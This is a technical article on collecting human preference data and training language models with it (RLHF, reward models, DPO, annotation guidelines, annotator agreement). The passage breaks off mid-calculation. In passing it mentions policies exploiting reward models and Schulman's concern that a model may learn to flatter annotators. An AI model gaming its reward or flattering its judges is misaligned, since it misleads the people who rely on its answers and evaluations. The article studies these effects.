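# Human preference data for aligning language models, and whether reinforcement learning is needed to use it

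## From human comparisons to a changed model

Human preference data is a record of people's choices between language model responses. A person called an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form a preference pair. Developers collect thousands of these pairs and use them to adjust the tone, length and format of a model's answers, and whether it complies with a request, asks a question back or refuses. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT. Developers fit a second model to the human choices so that it can score any response, then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy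 and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

A model that has only been pretrained to predict text tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with what look like fragments of a web page, including a line about gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gives Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stops. Much of that change comes from training the model to imitate question-and-answer examples. Preference pairs mostly refine style, where a developer can tell that one answer is better but would struggle to write down the rule.

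### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that says how good an outcome was, and no formula defines a good tone or a helpful refusal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often maximise it without doing what anyone wanted. Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, measures word overlap with a human-written summary, and critics have long complained that it tracks human judgement poorly.

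Developers could instead pay people to write ideal answers and train the model to imitate them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that imitation training does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce weak examples along with good ones. Writing a good answer is also harder than judging one, since people can recognise a good backflip, or a good explanation of a tax rule, without being able to produce one.

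In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), annotators had trouble making fine, consistent distinctions when they rated answers on an absolute scale. Consistent ratings would carry more information than a choice between answers, but experiments on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. However, a comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice, and it produces a winner even when both answers are bad.

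### One prompt through the original pipeline

Most later work starts from the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It has three stages, which a single prompt can illustrate. In an example from the RLHF Book, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One possible answer bluntly tells them that they'll be fine and should practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another gives nearly the same advice in a warm tone. It acknowledges the stress, calls the reaction normal, and suggests running through the presentation once, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then resting.

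The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example responses to many prompts, and the developer trains the pretrained model to predict those responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After this training, the model replies to the anxious speaker instead of continuing their message. If the developer samples several replies, some are blunt and some are warm.

In the second stage, an annotator sees such replies side by side and picks one, say the warm one. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The developer then copies the SFT model and replaces its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training on the pairs raises that number for chosen responses and lowers it for rejected ones. The result is a reward model, which is useful because it can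 score responses no person has read.

Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. No annotator takes part, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. Developers used reinforcement learning because ordinary training would require differentiating the score back through the sampled text to the parameters, which is not possible when the text is a string of discrete word choices. The early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that estimates a useful direction of change from sampled responses and their scores, and keeps each update small.

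Left alone, this stage would drive the model toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. For a prompt x and a response y the language model actually earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training has made the warm answer ten times as likely as it was. The penalty is then 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. If the warm answer scores one point above the blunt one, the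 shift still pays. It would take an increase of about 22,000-fold for the penalty to use up the whole point, which is less extreme than it sounds, because any particular response of fifty words starts out with a minute probability.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their experiments on writing style, because their annotators judged only style.

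A developer can repeat the second and third stages, using new comparisons of the improved model's responses to train a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were of responses from models that had only been through SFT.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The step from choices to scores rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden score, and the chance that a judge picks item A over item B depends only on the difference between the two scores, d = r(A) − r(B):

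P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If the warm and blunt answers have equal scores, annotators should choose each 50% of the time. If the warm answer scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of two points and 95% for three. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. One point on the reward scale corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

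Developers train the reward model to produce scores that make the annotators' actual choices probable under the formula. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and rises to 1.31 when it trails by one point. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing, so most of the learning comes from pairs that it scores closely or orders wrongly.

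Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes no prediction. So if an answer about stage fright scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 1, the first is not necessarily better. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that annotators almost never make mistakes when the difference in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

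A more basic doubt is whether preferences fit on one scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. The usual justification for a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms, including one that rules out such cycles, behaves as if maximising one quantity. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert concedes that essentially none of the axioms holds for annotators, whose preferences drift while they work, depend on framing and mix several qualities together. He still calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. A reward model can order most pairs correctly even if its assumptions about preferences are false.

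### Policies, and what "online" means

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action in every situation. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise follows a very simple policy. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. This setting is simpler than playing a game or controlling a robot because each episode has only one prompt, one response and one score, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

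On-policy data are responses that the model produced in its current state. The blunt and warm answers are on-policy for the SFT model that wrote them, but they become off-policy after some thousands of updates. By then the model may never write the blunt answer, and it may have developed a new fault that the old pair provides no information about, such as writing three paragraphs of reassurance before any advice.

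Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs throughout. Online training keeps generating new responses from the model as it changes and scoring them. Confusingly, Ziegler and colleagues used the terms in an older sense, calling their data collection online when people kept labelling new responses during training and offline when all the labels were for the original model's responses. PPO generated new responses in both cases, and only the human labels differed. On summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the policy trained with continuing labels 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks, the two policies did about equally well. A method can therefore train on new responses without collecting new human judgements.

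### A short history

By 2008, researchers were training simple agents on human ratings. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, extended the idea to deep neural networks. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the style of a language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained a version whose output people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used the method for summaries, and their model beat an imitation-trained model ten times its size. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022. Later that year OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it said was trained with the same methods apart from small changes in data collection.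 In May 2023 *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, showed that developers could train the policy on preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. The method, DPO, has no separate reward model and generates no responses during training. It caught on that autumn with two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, after their developers found that it needed an unusually low learning rate. Developers now use preference training alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, supplies the score.

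### Four questions in one

DPO set off an argument about whether the reinforcement learning in RLHF had ever been necessary. Lambert raised the question in December 2023 in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, and answered that nobody yet had the evidence. To keep the debate simple, he left out the distinctions between online and offline and between on-policy and off-policy. These are hard to leave out, because switching from PPO to DPO on a fixed dataset removes the separate reward model, the fresh responses and the reinforcement learning algorithm all at once.

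In an example the post quotes, the developers of Starling, an open model with 7 billion parameters, tried DPO, saw no significant improvement over their starting model, and released a model trained with online reinforcement learning instead. The difference could be due to reinforcement learning itself, fresh responses or a good reward model. It could also be due to the starting model, which had already been through a different kind of offline preference training, as the developers noted. Learning anything from such results requires asking four questions separately.

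- Does a model need feedback on its own outputs, or is imitation of good examples enough? Imitation never shows the model which of its habits are bad. The summarisation result from 2020 favours feedback, though the examples to imitate there were summaries by ordinary Reddit users, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.
- Does training need a separate reward model? DPO does without one by treating the policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference model's, as an implicit score. A separate model can grade any number of new responses cheaply, and a developer can combine it with other scores, such as whether a program runs. It also gives the policy something to exploit.
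- Does training need fresh samples from the changing model? Fixed pairs say less and less about a policy that has moved away from them. Fresh samples help only as far as the scores on them are right, and a reward model fitted to the old responses may misjudge the new ones.
- Does it need a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO? A developer can also sample several fresh responses, keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n) and train the model to imitate it, or turn the fresh responses into new pairs for DPO. The RLHF Book reports that methods based on reinforcement learning keep winning out over such simpler alternatives, and admits that the advantage is hard to quantify.

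Existing methods combine the ingredients in different ways:

| Method | Feedback on model outputs | Separate reward model | Fresh samples | Reinforcement learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written answers | No | No | No | No |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | Yes, sometimes on another model's outputs | No | No | No |
| DPO in rounds, on newly sampled pairs | Yes | Optional, to label the pairs | Each round | No |
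| Best-of-n, then imitation of the winners | Yes | Yes | Each round | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Continuously | Yes |

A fair test of whether fresh samples help would compare DPO run in rounds with DPO run on a fixed set, using the same number of pairs and the same source of labels. Testing PPO fairly would mean comparing it with one of the methods that sample in rounds, using the same reward model and number of responses for both.

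## How developers collect preference annotations

Every method in this debate, except SFT on human-written answers, starts from people's choices between responses. The result depends on what those people saw, what their employer asked them to value and which of their choices the developer discarded. Three projects have unusually full public records. The first is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. The second is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for an early assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The third is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which released more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA had commissioned, along with the annotators' guidelines.

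### From a prompt to a training pair

Developers get prompts from annotators, customers or public datasets. Anthropic's annotators typed whatever they wanted help with into a chat window. OpenAI also began with prompts that its annotators wrote, because people rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. It later relied mostly on prompts that customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 prompts per customer and filtered out personal details. NVIDIA drew on WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled across topics, languages and levels of complexity.

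Annotators who write their own prompts know what they wanted, so they don't have to guess as they would with a stranger's prompt. But the model may learn to flatter annotators who judge responses to their own prompts, a concern that Lambert raises in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, and credits to John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors.

Suppose NVIDIA's pool of prompts includes the panicking speaker's message. The annotator first decides whether to skip it. NVIDIA had annotators skip requests for unsafe content, for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, for answers of more than 2,000 words, and for anything that needed internet access or knowledge of events after July 2024. The message about stage fright should pass, although it is fairly similar to one of NVIDIA's examples of a prompt to skip, a question about feeling depressed or suicidal.

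The developer then needs at least two responses to each prompt. Anthropic took each pair from one model or two. Bai and colleagues started with a 52-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained on any comparisons, moved on to best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16, and finished with RLHF-trained models that they updated roughly every week. NVIDIA took each pair from two different models in a set of 17. Lambert advises developers to compare responses from their own current family of models, because models differ in how they tend to respond. NVIDIA's pairs are public, and nearly everyone who uses them is training a model from outside that set, so the pairs are off-policy by Lambert's standard.

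Annotation interfaces vary a good deal. Anthropic's annotators chose between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. To collect data on harmlessness, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. These conversations therefore got worse as they went on, whereas ordinary ones improved. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue conversations from the better reply.

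OpenAI collected annotations on two screens. On one, annotators scored each response from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. On the other, they ranked all the responses from best to worst.

NVIDIA's annotators did the most writing. They rated each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explained the helpfulness rating in two to ten sentences. Then they marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or both as invalid, and explained why in 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine to check facts but not a chatbot.

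The warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker give nearly the same advice, so they should score about equally for correctness and coherence. None of the five scales measures tone, but an annotator who thinks a frightened person needs reassurance can rate the warm reply higher for overall helpfulness and prefer it for that reason. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, an annotator who considers the replies tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, which is probably the blunt reply.

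Three to five people judge each NVIDIA sample independently. Suppose five people compare a warm reply with a blunt one, where negative scores favour the warm reply and positive scores favour the blunt one, and they answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. NVIDIA keeps the three scores that lie closest together (−2, −2 and −1), averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. The overall label is −2, which does not show that two people preferred the blunt reply. The warm reply becomes the chosen response and the blunt one becomes the rejected response.

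Wang and colleagues drop a sample if any annotator marks both responses as invalid, which removes the worst comparisons between two bad responses. They also drop it if the three closest ratings differ by more than two points. Samples whose average rating rounds to zero stay in the public dataset, but the team doesn't train reward models on them. Together, these rules ensure that the three retained annotators agree on the winner in every pair used to train the reward model. The scale has no zero, so annotators who disagree about the winner can stay within two points of each other only if they all answered "slightly better", and then their average rounds to zero. This filtering accounts for some of the high agreement in the finished dataset.

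### Written definitions of a good answer

Anthropic gave its annotators the least guidance and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but annotators often preferred responses with broken web links, even though they could have checked the links by clicking them.

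OpenAI and NVIDIA wrote detailed rules, and it is mostly through these that a developer's ideas about style reach the model:

- **Length.** OpenAI's annotators counted rambling, and repeating information from the question, against a response. NVIDIA's were not supposed to let length affect their choice directly, except to break a tie. They penalised irrelevant padding as a lack of coherence and missing information as a lack of completeness.
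- **Format.** If a user asks for a table and gets a bullet list, NVIDIA's annotators treat this as a failure to follow instructions, which is more serious than untidy formatting. Otherwise they generally favour lists, tables and paragraphs that make an answer easier to read. For code, they also check for enough comments and an established coding style.
- **Tone.** OpenAI listed kindness, respect and consideration under harmlessness. NVIDIA's annotators mark down unexplained changes of style within a conversation, but warmth has no scale of its own.
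- **Hedging and questions.** OpenAI used the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A response that calls the reason unclear is a bad one, because it should reject the premise. If an instruction is too confusing to follow, the model should ask for clarification. NVIDIA's annotators likewise favour a response that deals openly with a false premise, an ambiguity or a question without a definite answer.
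- **Refusal.** NVIDIA's annotators have a box to tick for an unwarranted refusal. But because they skip unsafe requests, they rarely see a refusal that is warranted. The dataset can teach a model not to refuse needlessly, and has very little to teach it about when to refuse.

OpenAI had annotators resolve conflicts between criteria differently at different stages. When labeling training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. They could still prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loan applications. In borderline cases, annotators asked themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Ouyang and colleagues had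 considered training the model to refuse some requests, but left that for later, partly because the model might start refusing innocent ones.

OpenAI published the evaluation instructions in full and later deleted them. Lambert reports in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that he recovered a copy, which he now hosts. These instructions are the best-known example of their kind, but the people who labeled the training data worked with helpfulness as the top priority.

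NVIDIA's annotators choose between responses mainly on overall helpfulness, followed by correctness, coherence, length and complexity, in that order. They consider how serious the errors are, not just how many there are. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators prefer the first because the user asked about the winner.

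### Rankings, ratings and ties

OpenAI and NVIDIA both collected ratings of single responses along with comparisons. Lambert reports that nearly everyone trains on the comparisons and keeps the ratings as background information. Developers can also turn ratings into pairs. Some developers did this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, by pairing the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

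Ranking many responses at once gives more pairs for each prompt an annotator reads, but the pairs overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass over the data made the reward model overfit. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

Developers also have to decide whether to allow ties. On a five-point scale, the middle option means that the responses are about equally good. Anthropic's scale had eight points and no middle option, so annotators had to favor one response. A forced choice should extract some information from people who would otherwise choose a tie to avoid deciding, but it also records guesses as preferences. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference, as they might have discarded ties, and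 treated all the others as equally strong. OpenAI instead encouraged annotators to mark ties between responses of similar quality, but also dropped the tied pairs before training.

The three designs differ less in practice than they appear to on the annotator's screen, because each team discarded close calls before training a reward model. Discarding them removes noise and probably also many comparisons decided only by style, since people tend to rate two competent answers as close when they differ slightly in warmth or length.

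### Feedback from users

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button collects the least information, one bit about one response. If a user gives a blunt reply a thumbs down, the developer doesn't know whether the user would have preferred a warm one. These votes also don't form preference pairs, so training on them requires a method designed for single-response ratings, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

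ChatGPT occasionally runs side-by-side tests, showing a user two responses to the same message and asking which is better. The user knows what they meant and may know more about the subject than any paid annotator. But users have no reason to answer carefully, and the company cannot slip in test questions or make them judge the same pair twice. Lambert received one such test in which the two responses had very similar content. He adds that there is little research on how small interface changes affect people's choices. For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

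Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed a way to find the careless users. The company generates the two responses with two different models, one of which is known to be better on average, and then looks at how often each user picks the better model. If p is the share of people who would prefer model A's response, then the chance that a particular user picks it is

1/2 + η · (p − 1/2)

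where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who chooses as the population does. Suppose that people in general prefer model A 70% of the time. A fully attentive user will also pick it about 70% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 will pick it 60% of the time, and someone clicking at random will pick it half the time. The company estimates η from each user's history and trains only on labels from people above some threshold. Cai and Li found that this filtering improved the trained models.

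The main analysis assumes that the better model wins equally often for every user. This is a large assumption where style is concerned. Someone who reads every response carefully but likes the weaker model's short answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove them. Filtering could therefore make the data cleaner but also narrow the range of tastes it represents.

Some developers use these choices only to compare models, not to train them. Arena, the company behind the public leaderboard once called Chatbot Arena, sells such comparisons to businesses. According to Lambert, its annualised revenue reached about $100 million within roughly eight months of the service's launch.

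### Correcting single words

Comparing responses is of little use if the model cannot produce a good one. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool from the Chinese AI company StepFun that lets annotators correct a response as they read. The annotator stops at the first inappropriate token and either picks one of the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types a replacement. The tool then deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The annotator repeats this until the response is good enough.

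Each session produces preference pairs as a by-product, with the finished response as the chosen one and the abandoned drafts as the rejected ones. A draft and its replacement are identical up to the corrected token, so the pair, unlike an ordinary comparison, shows exactly where the rejected response went wrong.

Yang and colleagues compared the tool with two established workflows, ranking four responses and editing one response by hand. Three annotators worked through 21 prompts that asked for descriptions of images:

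| | Ranking four responses | Editing by hand | Token-level correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 seconds | 681 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 seconds | 711 seconds | 516 seconds |
| Prompts that ended with an acceptable response | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
| Change in perplexity | −0.8% | +36.3% | +0.9% |

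Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model the team wants to train. Hand editing raised perplexity by more than a third, while token-level correction kept it nearly as low as that of the model's own unedited responses. Across about 132,000 sessions in StepFun's production work, the model generated 97% of the tokens in accepted responses and annotators typed less than 1%.

At the median, correction was only about as fast as ranking, so its advantage was that every prompt ended with a usable answer. The study was very small, and because each workflow ran on different software, it is hard to separate the benefit of the method from that of the interface. StepFun has not yet tested whether training on the corrections produces a better model. Correction also works better for faults with a definite location, such as a wrong shape in an image description, than for faults spread through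 the whole answer. An answer that is too long or slightly cold throughout may have no first wrong word to click on.

### InstructGPT's annotators, data and results

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. The rough thresholds were 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers could not legally select people by demographic group, so they asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. During the project, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and revised instructions that proved confusing.

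The contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 training prompts for SFT. The reward model's training data covered 33,207 prompts, 26,584 written by customers and 6,623 by contractors. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million before ties were removed. About 46% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text and 11% asked it to brainstorm, so most had no single correct answer. At least 96% of the data was in English.

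In the main human evaluation, annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples to follow. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

These figures combine the effects of imitation and feedback. In a less quoted comparison that comes closer to separating them, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. This is good evidence that feedback on model outputs added something beyond imitation of the demonstrations OpenAI had, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of PPO.

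Many of the judges had also produced the training labels, so Ouyang and colleagues recruited a separate group who had not, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they came from the same two suppliers, and none of the judges were the customers who had written the prompts. The researchers described the model as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

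### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's dataset has 40,476 comparisons in four subsets, which had different requirements for annotators. The last column gives the three places where most annotators lived.

| Subset | Comparisons | Extra requirement | Supplier | Main locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
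| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

The code covers 14 programming languages, and Python accounts for 38% of it. The multilingual part covers 13 languages, led by Chinese with 30%, then Korean, French and Spanish. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. On average, each contributed only about 20 to 30 judgements to the finished dataset, so no individual's taste can have much influence. In Anthropic's project, by contrast, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workforce.

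The choice of supplier may have affected the labels. In the three subsets from Scale AI, annotators mostly called one response "better" and used the milder options less. Translated's annotators clustered around "slightly better", which left many samples near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. The data don't show which explanation is right. If training caused the difference, a developer who treats "much better" as a measure of quality is partly measuring how the supplier trained its annotators.

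The written reasons are rare evidence of what annotators had in mind. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found that about 49% mentioned correctness, 50% coherence and 31% length or detail. The last figure is high for a criterion meant to matter directly only in a tie. But the keywords include "detailed" and "thorough", so some of these annotators were probably praising an answer's content.

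Reward models that NVIDIA trained on the data scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. Those tests measure whether a reward model picks the right response from a pair, which is weak evidence of whether people will like the style of a policy trained with it.

### Buying the data

Most developers buy preference data from suppliers such as Scale AI. Lambert, who bought human data while at the AI company Hugging Face, gives the fullest public account of the process. He says a typical contract costs about $500,000, although his textbook calls this a smaller deal, and the largest contracts vary widely in price.

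The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyer and supplier use the first batches to work out what the instructions should have said, and the buyer throws much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. A team that lacks a working training pipeline by then may be unable to tell good data from bad while new batches keep arriving. It may also be paying people to compare responses from a model it has already lost confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never contributes to a finished model.

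He describes a market that favours large or famous customers. Suppliers are short of annotators and schedule them weeks or months ahead, so a buyer who wants to wait for a better model often can't. They offer discounts on first batches. Some delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and others advertised customers they had never worked with. This is one practitioner's account, which gives few names and would be hard for anyone outside the business to check.

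Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which partly explains why so little is available. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data along with the collection method. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases to come close. Many smaller teams give up on human data and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

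Even less is public about the leading commercial models. The detailed records from OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2022, and neither company discloses its current instructions to annotators or its balance of human and AI labels. OpenAI does publish a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But outsiders cannot see how OpenAI turns it into instructions, how annotators apply them, or whether the resulting labels produce the intended behaviour. If a current chatbot is too wordy or too quick to apologise, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cause was the annotators' preferences, the guidelines or a later stage of training.

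### Who the annotators are

For its most important tasks, Anthropic relied on about 30 people. Roughly half came from Upwork, where it paid by the hour, and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. Those paid by the task hurried through their conversations and took on more of them, so they produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations with hourly pay. They aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and raised the rate for tasks that used slower models. They warned people who were trying to provoke harmful responses that the results might upset them, and often invited them to switch to ordinary conversations.

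Nineteen of InstructGPT's annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Most were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, and six found the work repetitive. More than half the team may not have replied, and the people who ran the survey also decided who got more work.

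NVIDIA left pay to its suppliers and reports only their policies. Scale AI sets rates by project, skill and local cost of living, and has an anonymous hotline for complaints. Translated promises to pay at least the local minimum wage, limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work, and lets annotators appeal against bad reviews. StepFun, unusually, employs its annotators full-time on a salary. None of the four companies states an hourly rate, and everything they report about working conditions comes from the employer, its suppliers or a survey the employer ran.

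## What preference labels measure, and how reliably

Each preference pair records one winner, but a second annotator might have chosen the other response. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 of Anthropic's pairs and found that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

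### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who click at random between two responses will agree half the time, so 63% is closer to chance than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two people chose independently. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both people choose each side of the screen half the time, p_e is 0.5, and 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.13 / 0.5 = 0.26.

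OpenAI, which had screened its applicants partly on agreement, reported higher figures. Ouyang and colleagues found that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of evaluators 77.3%. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict on each pair agreed 61.65% of the time. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people judged pairs from Anthropic's public dataset and matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

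| Labels compared | Agreement | Kappa, if each side wins half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's participants and Anthropic's published labels | 56.1% | 0.12 |
| Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF*, overall verdict | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| InstructGPT's training annotators | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's separate evaluators | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The prompts and responses differed between projects, so some of these gaps may reflect easier pairs rather than better annotators.

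NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has a higher kappa, 0.89, but it isn't comparable with the kappas in the table because Wang and colleagues used a weighted version of the statistic. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size on their scale from −3 to +3. The penalty is 36 for a disagreement between −3 and +3, and 4 for one between −1 and +1. It is also 4 for a disagreement between −3 and −1, although both annotators preferred the same response.

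Wang and colleagues also calculated the agreement figure of 0.89 after their filtering, which could have raised it substantially. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three of them must agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement from random choices. NVIDIA's scale has six points, which leaves more room for disagreement, and the filter discards no votes when only three people judged a pair. Even so, two of its annotators picked at random would probably agree less than 0.89 suggests.

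### From agreement to error rates

Suppose that one response in each pair is truly better, that two annotators each pick it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

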